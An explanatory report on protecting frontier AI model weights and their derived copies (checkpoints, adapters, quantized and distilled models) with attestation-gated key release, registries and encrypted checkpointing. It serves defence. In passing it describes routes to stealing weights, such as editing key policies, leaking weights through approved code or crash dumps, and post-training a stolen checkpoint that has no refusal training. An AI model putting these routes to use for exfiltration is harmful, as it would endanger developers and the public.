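# Protecting training checkpoints, fine-tunes and compressed copies of frontier AI models

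## What counts as a copy of a model, and how attestation controls who can read it

A large AI model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers, which take a developer months of computing time to find. Anyone who holds the files can run the model on rented hardware, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are worth stealing because they cost far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

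A thief could take files other than the released model. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes "additional (less secure) copies", such as files left over from training and a copy that a researcher meant to be temporary. A thief who gets one of these doesn't need to defeat the protection around the main copy.

### Weights and the files made from them

Weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. A model turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, in which each weight multiplies some intermediate value. For example, a weight of 0.5 turns a value of 4 into 2. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

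A checkpoint is a snapshot of the model saved during training so that a crashed run can resume from the last save. It often includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two averages per weight. If each weight and each average takes four bytes, a model with one billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and a full checkpoint takes up about 12.

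A fine-tune is a version of a model made by training it further on narrower data. For example, a hospital might train a general model on its own discharge letters. This usually produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the original, that keeps most of the model's general abilities.

An adapter does a similar job with a small file of weight changes, which software applies to the base model. It cannot run without that model. In the common low-rank form, two matrices of 4,096 by 16 numbers encode the changes to a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. The matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the block's 16.8 million.

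A quantized copy is the same model with each weight rounded to fewer bits. One trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding lowers quality somewhat, but RAND found that 4-bit versions still perform decently and advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight.

A distilled model is a model, usually smaller, trained to imitate another model's outputs. For example, a developer might ask its largest model a million programming questions, save the answers, and train a model a tenth of the size on them. The smaller model contains none of the larger model's weights but has some of its capabilities.

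Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes an input. A model with 80 layers and 4,096 values per layer produces about 330,000 of them for every token it reads, and researchers save them to study how the model works. Saved activations can reveal the model's weights. For example, if a step multiplies its input by a single weight, an input of 2 and an output of 6 show that the weight is 3.

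A derived copy is any file that is made from a model and carries some of its abilities or reveals some of its weights. Plaintext access is the ability to read such a file's contents unencrypted. Ordinary disk encryption does little to limit plaintext access among staff, because the storage system decrypts the file for everyone who has permission to open it. The file must also be decrypted before the model can run, because the processor needs the actual numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them not yet usable at the scale of AI inference (running a finished model).

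### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data during that last stage, while a program is using it. It is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The hardware encrypts that memory and disables debugging tools that would let an operator watch a program run. TEEs are common. Phones use them for fingerprint or face recognition and to protect cryptographic keys, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Cloud companies offer TEEs to businesses as "confidential computing". Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia has added them to the accelerators on which AI models run, though the accelerator versions still have gaps.

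Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in a TEE. Without it, a developer could not tell whether a TEE is real or is running the right program, and isolation would be of little use. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. This hash is called the measurement. The processor then signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of expected measurements is, and how far one trusts the hardware vendor's signing system.

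*RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for remote attestation, supplies the usual names for the parties. The "attester" produces "evidence" about itself, a "verifier" checks the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For example, a bank's server might refuse to transact with another machine until it has this result. When attestation controls access to a decryption key, the service that holds the key usually acts as both verifier and relying party.

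### Releasing the key to one file

In attestation-gated key release, a key service gives a decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches an approved list. The sequence below applies the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic to a single checkpoint.

1. The developer generates a random data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. A key service encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The developer stores the wrapped data key beside the file and destroys the unwrapped one.
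3. A program on the host machine starts a TEE and loads into it the code that will use the checkpoint. This code contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
4. The hardware measures the code, along with the operating system and the startup process beneath it.
5. The code in the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and the public key.
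6. The TEE sends this document and the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy, the list of approved code.
7. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key, and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot read it, because the private key exists only inside the TEE.
8. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory.

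A verifier can add a random number for the hardware to sign in step 5, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The sequence works equally well for a released model, an adapter or a folder of activations, but some files need to be read by more programs than others. A released model needs one program that loads it and answers requests. A checkpoint may need to be open to training, testing and debugging code, and somebody must write and review all of that code and keep it on the list.

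The arrangement stops a person from reading the file directly. An administrator with full control of the host sees only encrypted memory, and a researcher who downloads the whole storage bucket gets only an encrypted file and a wrapped key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who already controls every machine and network outside the TEE. They still consider theft of the encrypted file somewhat important, because an attacker can store it until the key leaks or the encryption fails.

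Attestation does not stop approved code from writing the weights out. A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey that covers TEEs, describes the aim of a trusted computer as faithful execution of a "correctly constructed" program, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a training script saves an unencrypted checkpoint to a shared drive every thousand steps. If the script is on the approved list, every measurement will match, the key service will give it the key, and the whole research team will have plaintext access to the weights.

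Some programs leak weights in ways that are harder for a reviewer to catch. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position, which an engineer can call repeatedly to extract the whole model. Another is code that lets the user choose any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), runs the model with it and reports the score. An engineer can recover the weights from those scores too. Reviewers must therefore consider what a program would allow over thousands of calls. They must also check that the program in the TEE is the one they read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

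The other weak point is the policy. Anyone who can edit it can add their own program to the approved list, or remove the attestation requirement and request the key directly. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder takes over the administrator account of a developer on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights, and gains the ability to decrypt them with "a simple policy edit". If a developer protects its checkpoints with TEEs but lets a large infrastructure team edit the policy, the checkpoints' security still depends on that team. Also, if the developer retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the flawed version, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

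Attestation can cover the model as well as the code. The measurement in step 4 normally doesn't cover the weights, because the same loading program can serve many models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the TEE hashes the weights of a frozen base model and its adapter once at startup, and the hardware signs the result. A verifier can then confirm which fine-tune is running.

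*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to making a derived copy. The TEE publishes an attested public key, which the developer uses to encrypt the model before sending it in. Code inside the TEE decrypts the model, quantizes it, and hashes both versions. The hardware signs the two hashes together, the quantized copy leaves encrypted, and the TEE shuts down. The quantized copy never exists in plaintext outside protected memory. The protocol is for safety testing of a single model, so it is evidence that the method works in principle, but not that a large developer could run all its compression this way.

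### Security Levels and the Weight Enclave

How much of this a developer needs depends on whom it expects to face. RAND's Security Levels grade the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who send untargeted attacks to everyone.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy openings and spend moderate effort on any one target.
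- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top nations can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable nation-states give top priority.

SL3 is the first level at which the attackers include insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system secured only to SL2. From SL3 upward, even authorized staff may work with any copy of the weights only through a reviewed interface, a server with limited output, or an isolated room, all of which make copying hard.

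SL4 adds TEEs, which must resist physical attack and run only audited, signed code. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and never leave it. This rule is stricter than the eight steps, in which an outside service holds the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service would have to run inside the TEE, and note that some current TEEs lack the permanent storage that would make this easy.

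At SL5, every copy must be kept either in a completely isolated network or in specialized hardware that cannot output weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about what SL4 and SL5 require, so those requirements are better read as informed estimates than as specifications.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt at a specification for the top security level. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from a non-profit task force that works with AI developers and data center operators. It centers on the Weight Enclave, an isolated network zone that holds every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into the model's internals. Each enclave occupies a single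 facility. Only tested and signed code may run there, and staff may not write and run code interactively. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, so that copying out a model would take impractically long even if the theft went undetected. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The enclave is only for "covered models", which pass a capability threshold set by the developer. The cap works only if the models are much larger than the data that legitimately leaves, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, and this assumption is weaker for small derived copies. The draft sets no figure for the cap, but RAND's SL5 benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month out of an isolated network. At that rate, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take 20 months, while a 1-gigabyte adapter would take about 14 hours.

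### The limits of confidential inference

The most detailed public design for attestation-gated release of model weights, a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers only inference. They leave training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internals) out of scope, although they say that confidential computing is relevant to all three. They also warn that "insecure backups of the model weights may defeat their confidentiality". In the ordinary case they describe, the developer encrypts the model only after finishing training outside any TEE, so unencrypted weights already exist in the developer's storage when the protection begins.

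For models whose dangerous capabilities call for SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), so that even the owner cannot read them directly. They sketch two ways to do this. The developer can harden the training servers as much as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as an encrypted copy is ready, or it can train the model inside a TEE. The first approach leaves the weights exposed throughout training, and its success depends on the developer finding every unencrypted file the run produced. They offer no design for the second.

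## Finding every copy a model leaves behind

A developer who wants to encrypt or destroy every unprotected copy of a model must first know where the copies are. Searching storage for known file names or sizes works poorly, because software renames, regroups and shrinks the weights as they pass between teams. It is better to list every program that reads the weights and find out what each one writes, where the output goes and who can open it.

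The table below is an inventory of one model's copies, from pretraining to retirement. Its last column assumes ordinary file permissions and no TEE. In a real inventory, the developer's own access lists would replace that column. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Rollout machines are servers used in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training (training done after pretraining). They run the current model to generate answers, and a training program adjusts the weights according to how well the answers score.

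| Stage | Copies | Where they sit | Who can normally read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Full checkpoints, partial saves between them, saved logits | Shared storage; disks and memory of the training servers | Training team, storage administrators, often the whole project group |
| Post-training | Starting checkpoint, fine-tunes, adapters, each new version sent to rollout machines | Shared storage; GPU and host memory of rollout machines, sometimes in other datacenters | Post-training teams, cluster administrators, other jobs with access to the same machines |
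| Evaluation and research | Merged weights without optimizer state, the same weights in another layout, saved activations | The evaluation cluster's own storage, research folders | Evaluation and research staff, the automated evaluation service |
| Conversion for serving | Quantized copies, distilled models, formats for particular inference software, rejected attempts | Build servers, engineers' working folders | Inference engineers, the automated build system |
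| Deployment | Released weights, cached files, crash dumps | Disk and memory of every inference server, crash-report storage | On-call engineers, cloud administrators |
| Retirement | Final checkpoints, old releases, backups | Long-term storage | Backup administrators, anyone whose old permissions still work |

### Copies from training

Large training runs save their state often because hardware fails often. Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster for its Llama 3 models averaged 7.8 failures a day, according to slides published by SNIA (2026), a storage industry association. (GPUs are the accelerators on which most large models train and run.)

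Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analyzed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs that used storage from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. The timing of the saves suggested that trainers save first to the disks inside the training servers and copy the result to shared storage less often. Local saves are useful because they usually survive a crash. In a Meta study that Lockwood cites, only 5 percent of failures disabled a whole server. Because these copies stay on the disk, they may still be there when a server is sent for repair or reassigned to another team.

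Some copies stay in memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps small saves in each server's memory and in the memory of other servers. These saves record only the changes since the last full checkpoint. The system moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. Epoch AI argues in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that large runs could recover from hardware failures using state held in other machines' memory. With either approach, an inventory that covered only shared storage would miss the newest copy of the model.

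A single server holds only part of a checkpoint, but that part can be large. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which trains on clusters of about 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. In five representative runs, each server wrote an average of 1.4 to 14 GB per save and read 351 to 1,134 GB when the run restarted. In the large text run, each server read 607 GB on restart, or 6 to 12 percent of a 5 to 10 TB checkpoint. Restarts are common during debugging. One job restarted four times in 111 minutes.

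ByteDance's engineers also save logits when they need to diagnose a run. In the large text run, each server wrote about 2 GB of logits at every training step, roughly every eight seconds. Someone with enough logits, and the text that produced them, could train an imitation of the model without its weights.

Reinforcement learning creates new copies of a model throughout training. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance production system, in which the trainer typically has new weights for the rollout machines every few to tens of minutes. At scale, each update sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs, some in other datacenters and some in spot machines, which the cluster can take back at any moment. A server lists which machines hold which version, and a machine that needs a version reads it directly from another machine's GPU memory, so there is no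 central store of weights. If a version that the system still needs is about to disappear, TensorHub copies it to ordinary host memory. The server's list could double as an inventory of copies in GPU memory, but any group of machines the system accepts as workers can collect the whole model from the others.

*RLBoost* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which every training server copies the full weights into a buffer in host memory and the rollout machines fetch them from there. A separate program manages the buffer. If that program crashes and the operating system is set to save its memory to disk for debugging, the crash dump could contain the entire model. Companies often collect such dumps in a central system that engineers from many teams can open.

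These transfers also change the files. The trainer in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step, renaming and regrouping them on the way. It never sends a further 95 GiB table because each engine keeps its own copy. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training and inference software lay out weights differently, so every transfer is also a conversion. A converted file has a different hash from the original, so a security team that scans its servers for the hashes of known checkpoints will not find the converted copies.

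### Copies from testing and serving

ByteDance evaluates models during training, usually every thousand steps. The evaluations run on separate clusters, often in other datacenters, because they can use older and cheaper hardware. According to Chen and colleagues, each evaluation fetches the latest checkpoint, discards the optimizer state, and writes the weights to local storage as safetensors, a standard file format for models. It then rewrites them in a layout that suits the evaluation cluster's GPUs. For one large multimodal model, which handles images and video as well as text, a single evaluation read 2.6 TB from another datacenter and wrote two new copies, of 1.7 TB and 1.4 TB.

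The merged copy is probably more useful to a thief than the checkpoint it came from, because it is smaller, in a standard format, and nearly ready to run.

Over 30 days, 19 pretraining runs produced 3,589 evaluations, or about six per run per day. ByteDance later sped up the process by copying checkpoints to the evaluation cluster in advance, which cut average merging time by 76 percent but added another copy to track. Banning these copies would make it harder to catch problems in training. In the same 30 days, the evaluations caught 156 critical regressions, in which the model had become worse without the training metrics necessarily showing it.

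Checkpoints also move between teams. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, describe how checkpoints pass from pretraining to post-training, and each stage may need them split across machines differently. If each team saves its own converted version, one checkpoint becomes several files with different owners.

A list of released models does not include the copies made while preparing, loading and running them. Engineers who prepare a model for release usually try several precisions and formats before choosing one, and the rejected versions may stay in their working folders. Common model-loading libraries also keep downloaded weights in a cache folder, by default in the user's home directory. A server's operating system keeps recently read files in memory, so weights can remain there after the program that used them has closed.

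### Storage for a one-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion weights for 90 days and saves a full checkpoint every hour. If each checkpoint stores every weight and its two optimizer averages as 32-bit numbers, it takes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB in total.

Suppose also that each training step takes 18 seconds and that the developer follows ByteDance's practice of evaluating every thousand steps, which means one evaluation every five hours. Each evaluation writes a merged copy and a copy in a new layout, both at 16 bits.

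| Copies | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints, all kept | 2,160 | 12 TB | 26 PB |
| Checkpoints if the developer keeps one a day | 90 | 12 TB | 1.1 PB |
| Evaluation copies, if nobody deletes them | 864 | 2 TB | 1.7 PB |
| Final weights at 4 bits | 1 | 0.5 TB | 0.5 TB |

Keeping only one checkpoint a day cuts checkpoint storage by 96 percent, but it leaves 90 versions of the model, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished one. The leftover evaluation copies take up more space than the daily archive. The archive's size does little to hinder a thief, who needs only one late checkpoint and can shrink it to half a terabyte by dropping the optimizer state and rounding the weights.

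Published practice is close to these assumptions. The five ByteDance runs saved checkpoints at intervals of 28 minutes to almost two hours, calculated by multiplying the steps between saves by the time per step. In Lockwood's data, an 800-billion-parameter run sent a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes, and the 40 runs averaged about 2,100 checkpoints each. Lockwood assumes 14 bytes per parameter instead of 12, which would raise the hourly total to about 30 PB. ByteDance's storage system keeps three replicas of each file by default, so 26 PB of checkpoints would fill 78 PB of disk.

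SNIA's slides model a much higher rate of 2,000 to 2,500 checkpoints a day for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or one every 30 to 40 seconds. At 12 TB each, one day's checkpoints would total 24 to 30 PB, about as much as the whole 90-day run in the example. A developer saving that often would almost certainly keep most checkpoints on local disks or in memory and record only changes. More of the inventory would then be short-lived copies outside shared storage.

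### A registry with inherited labels

A registry is a database with one entry for each copy. Each entry should record the file's parent, the step that made it, its location, the key that encrypts it (a later section covers the encryption itself) and the person responsible for it. It also needs a label that sets how strictly the developer protects the file. Four entries for the example model might look like this:

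| File | Parent | Step | Location | Key | Owner | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-2160 | C-2159 | Training, hour 2,160 | Training storage | K1 | Pretraining lead | Highest |
| E-432 | C-2160 | Merge shards, drop optimizer state | Evaluation cluster | K2 | Evaluation lead | Highest |
| Q-7 | E-432 | Round to 4 bits | Build server | K3 | Serving lead | Highest |
| D-1 | Q-7 and S-3 | Train small model S-3 on Q-7's outputs | Research storage | K4 | Research lead | Highest, pending review |

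The parent column lets a security team trace a problem. If someone steals K2, the team can see at once that the thief may have E-432. If the team finds a backdoor in C-2160, it can list every file made from that file.

Labels should pass from parent to child automatically. ByteDance's 3,589 evaluations each wrote at least two new copies, or about 240 files a day, which is too many for anyone to label reliably by hand. It is also hard to trace a copy's parent afterwards, because converted files have new names, layouts and hashes. To show that one file came from another, an investigator would have to decrypt both and compare the numbers. The program that makes the copy should record the parent when it writes the file.

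Under a simple rule, a child takes the strictest label among its parents. In the table, D-1 takes the highest label from Q-7 even if S-3 was an unimportant small model. Only a named person can lower the label, and the registry records the reason. Without this rule, a new file starts with no label, and how it is treated depends on whoever happens to notice it.

The key service can enforce the rule by refusing to release a parent's key unless the job has declared what it will write, and the storage system can reject any output that lacks a registry entry. The key service's log gives the security team a second record to compare with the registry. For conversions inside a TEE, the hardware can supply stronger evidence. The signed pair of hashes in *Attestable Audits*, one for the original model and one for the quantized copy, is in effect a registry entry that an administrator cannot forge without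 defeating the TEE.

Crash dumps and caches are harder to track, because the system writes them without an instruction from the program that holds the weights. One solution is to label the machine as well as the file, so that everything the machine writes after it receives a protected key inherits the label. That would also restrict harmless output such as benchmark scores, and researchers would soon ask for exceptions. The developer would need a reviewed route for releasing small outputs of known types.

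A registry can't sensibly list every copy in memory. If a trainer sends new weights to 100 rollout groups every 20 minutes, it makes 7,200 copies a day. It is more practical to record each version once, with the group of machines allowed to hold it, and check that group against a live list like TensorHub's.

Existing guidance covers parts of this. RAND includes centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems starting at SL2, because many other controls depend on it. A separate RAND list of controls includes a central inventory of "production" models, a term that could exclude most of the files in the example. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls for a broader registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, but doesn't mention recording which model each copy came from. For files that run in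 a TEE, the developer should also record a hash, since attestation normally covers only the code. Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, pins and verifies model weights separately for this reason.

### Signs of an incomplete inventory

An outside reviewer can often tell that a registry is incomplete without finding the missing files. These are the most useful signs:

- The totals don't match. If the registry lists 1.1 PB of checkpoints and the storage system holds 9 PB in three replicas, about 5.7 PB of that has no explanation.
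- A run that saved hourly for 90 days has fewer than 2,160 entries and no deletion records to account for the difference.
- The key service released a key to a job that has neither an output in the registry nor a declaration that it would write nothing.
- The registry contains only successful work. Real projects leave failed runs, rejected quantized copies and files from debugging sessions.
- Every entry is in shared storage, although the training software saves to local disks first.
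- A researcher can load last month's checkpoint on a machine that the registry doesn't list.

Storage logs help find copies missing from the registry. For their performance study, Chen and colleagues recorded the path, type, size and time of each storage operation. A security team could search similar records for jobs that read terabytes of weights and have no entry in the registry. This would not catch copies that move directly between machines' memory without passing through the storage system.

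### Where developers keep weights today

The most direct public statement about weights outside datacenters comes from Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the task force behind the draft SL5 standard. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that developers would probably reduce this until weights stayed only in datacenters. Thiergart named no company and gave no figures. In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some much further behind. Any developer with weights on laptops would have fallen short of RAND's SL2 benchmark on centralizing copies.

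Newer evidence is indirect, because it concerns security in general and does not establish where a company keeps its weights. In October 2026, after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' calls for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

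The ByteDance studies are better evidence because they describe production systems in detail. They show weights held in training clusters, in evaluation clusters in other datacenters, and in the memory of spot machines. However, they come from one company and measure speed, not who has access. It is unclear whether frontier developers have since removed weights from staff laptops, so a reviewer should ask for device scans and records of large transfers to staff machines.

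## Protecting checkpoints while a model trains

A developer may save thousands of checkpoints during a long training run and release a descendant of only the last few. Checkpoints are harder to keep inside a TEE than a finished model, because the training software writes them throughout the run and must be able to reload them within minutes on whatever machines still work. How much effort to put into protecting them depends on what a thief could do with an unfinished model.

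### What an unfinished model is worth

Frontier developers do not publish their checkpoints, so the evidence comes from smaller open models whose makers released checkpoints at regular intervals. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses several such families, including OLMo, Pythia and LLM360. The results below come from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and frontier models may differ in detail.

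Simple skills seem to appear early. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers only the first trillion tokens of each run, because most such skills were expected to emerge by then. Harder skills keep improving for much longer. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 checkpoints of an open model with 7 billion weights, saved between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 13.66 to 43.54 percent. These checkpoints had no post-training. After post-training, the finished model scored 66.46 percent on HumanEval+, a stricter version of the same test.

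A thief with a late pretraining checkpoint can do the post-training alone, since it takes far less computing than pretraining and good training examples are public. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints general post-training with only 50,000 examples. A raw checkpoint also hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the thief has no safeguards to remove.

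An earlier checkpoint can be more useful to a thief than the last one. Wen and colleagues post-trained OLMo 3 checkpoints on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3 percent, against 29.8 percent for one saved after 4.9 trillion. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final one from pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three other open models. Someone who steals an archive of checkpoints can therefore post-train several and keep the one that performs best.

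Wen and colleagues picked their checkpoint with tests that take little compute, but scores on those tests vary widely between nearby checkpoints. On one, which checks whether the model does a sum or just continues a sequence of answers, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable over the same run. A developer that sets protection by testing single checkpoints could test one during a temporary drop and protect it too little. It is safer to label the whole run according to the ability the developer expects the model to reach.

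Mid-run checkpoints tend to be weaker than finished models trained on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models whose whole run was 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and on mathematics. One likely reason is that developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, towards the end of a run. A thief with some computing power could probably recover part of the difference by training the checkpoint a little longer at a falling rate.

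The optimizer state makes it easier to resume training in this way. Adam's two running averages track the gradient g (how much the loss changes when a given weight changes) and its square:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. Each step multiplies the influence of older gradients by β, so their influence fades quickly. With β₂ = 0.95, a common setting, a gradient from 100 steps ago has 0.6 percent of the influence of the newest one. A thief without the optimizer state could start with empty averages and rebuild them in a few hundred steps, or in a few thousand if β₂ is 0.999. The state makes up two-thirds of a 12-byte-per-weight checkpoint but is of little use to someone who only wants to post-train and run the model. It is more useful to a rival that wants to continue pretraining.

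### A protected save and restart

The following sequence applies to a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and an Intel or AMD processor that supports TEEs. Each GPU holds one shard, a part of the weights and optimizer state.

1. The shard sits unencrypted in the GPU's protected memory.
2. The GPU encrypts the shard with a session key, which it agreed with the CPU TEE at startup, and sends it over the PCIe link that joins the two. The host can watch this traffic but sees only encrypted data.
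3. The CPU TEE decrypts the shard in its own protected memory and encrypts it again with a data key for this save. The cipher, AES-GCM, adds a tag that exposes any later change. The tag also covers the run's name, the step and the shard number, so nobody can slip in a shard from another save.
4. The CPU TEE writes the encrypted shard to a local disk or shared storage, and adds its hash to a list of all the shards in the save.
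5. When a machine fails, the scheduler picks replacements and starts a TEE on each with the approved training code.
6. Each TEE gets the data key from the key service by presenting fresh attestations from its processor and its GPUs.
7. Each TEE reads the shards it needs, checks the tags and hashes, and passes the shards to its GPUs under new session keys.

The second encryption is necessary because the session key disappears when the machine restarts. The developer should not seal the data key (lock it to one machine's hardware), because the key would be lost with that machine. A restart on a different number of machines may also require any of them to read any shard.

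This adds a modest amount of time to each save. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB/s per GPU for large encrypted copies between GPU and host. They also report 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. If each GPU holds 100 GB of state, a save takes about 10 seconds at the higher encrypted speed and a reload about 29 seconds at the lower one. With one save an hour, saving takes 0.3 percent of the run. A developer that saves every 30 seconds would have to send only the changes.

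Extra processor threads do not speed up these copies, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core, but copies to several GPUs can run in parallel. The second encryption can continue after training resumes. Asad and Grunseid give 13.9 GB/s as the limit of one core. At that rate, eight GPUs' worth of state would take about a minute to encrypt on one core and about seven seconds on eight.

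Attestation is also quick for a single machine. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases keys only after checking both the processor and the GPU. The whole exchange took about 1.2 seconds for an Intel TEE with one H200 GPU. The verifier ran on the same machine, so a real network would add some delay. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs has about 2,000 servers, and a key service would need 39 minutes to handle them one after another, so it must be able to serve them all at once.

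The GPU check normally relies on two online NVIDIA services, one that lists revoked certificates and one that supplies the expected measurements. An outage at either could delay a restart. Developers should keep verified local copies of this data, and those training on a network with no outside connection must do so.

### How many keys, and who can use them

The table applies four key policies to the earlier example of a one-trillion-weight model that saves every hour for 90 days.

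| Policy | Number of keys | What one leaked key opens |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the run | 1 | Every checkpoint |
| One key per day | 90 | 24 checkpoints |
| One key per save | 2,160 | One checkpoint |
| Separate keys for weights and optimizer state | 4,320 | Half of one checkpoint |

The key service can easily manage thousands of keys, because each is 32 bytes long and can be computed on request from one master secret and the step number. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model are about 4 billion tokens apart. With one key per checkpoint, its run of 6.1 trillion tokens would need roughly 1,500 keys. Apertus-8B, saved every 210 billion tokens over 15 trillion, would need about 70.

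Using one key for the whole run can also exceed the cipher's usage limit. NIST, the US standards institute, limits an AES-GCM key to about 4.3 billion encryptions when software picks each starting value at random. Encrypting all 26 PB of hourly checkpoints in 1 MB pieces would take about 26 billion encryptions. With one key per save, each key would handle about 12 million.

Using more keys protects against theft less than the table suggests, because a thief with the key to one late checkpoint gets nearly everything the run produced. Separate keys are mainly useful for limiting permissions, so that an evaluation job, for example, can receive only the key to one save's weights. They also make it possible to delete one checkpoint by destroying its key.

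Large clusters fail several times a day, so a crashed run has to restart without waiting for a person. The policy should release keys automatically to the same training code on the same cluster. Any other request, such as a new version of the code, a different cluster or an export, should need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues also require dual authorization for critical operations on covered models.

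Frequent code changes make this rule hard to keep. Every edit to the training code changes its measurement, and debugging can mean several restarts in quick succession, as it did at ByteDance. Having reviewers approve each edit slows the run, but the check offers little protection if engineers approve their own edits. Engineers can do most debugging on a small throwaway model outside the TEE, but some faults appear only at full scale, so the developer also needs reviewers on call.

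Someone with permission to manage the machines may also be able to read the checkpoint. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine as the operating system's most privileged user. The hardware attestation still passes, because it covers how the machine started. EnclaveX therefore measures the application separately, gives the key only to that application, and disables memory dumps in the guest operating system. A reviewer who sees only machine-level attestation should ask who can log in to the machine.

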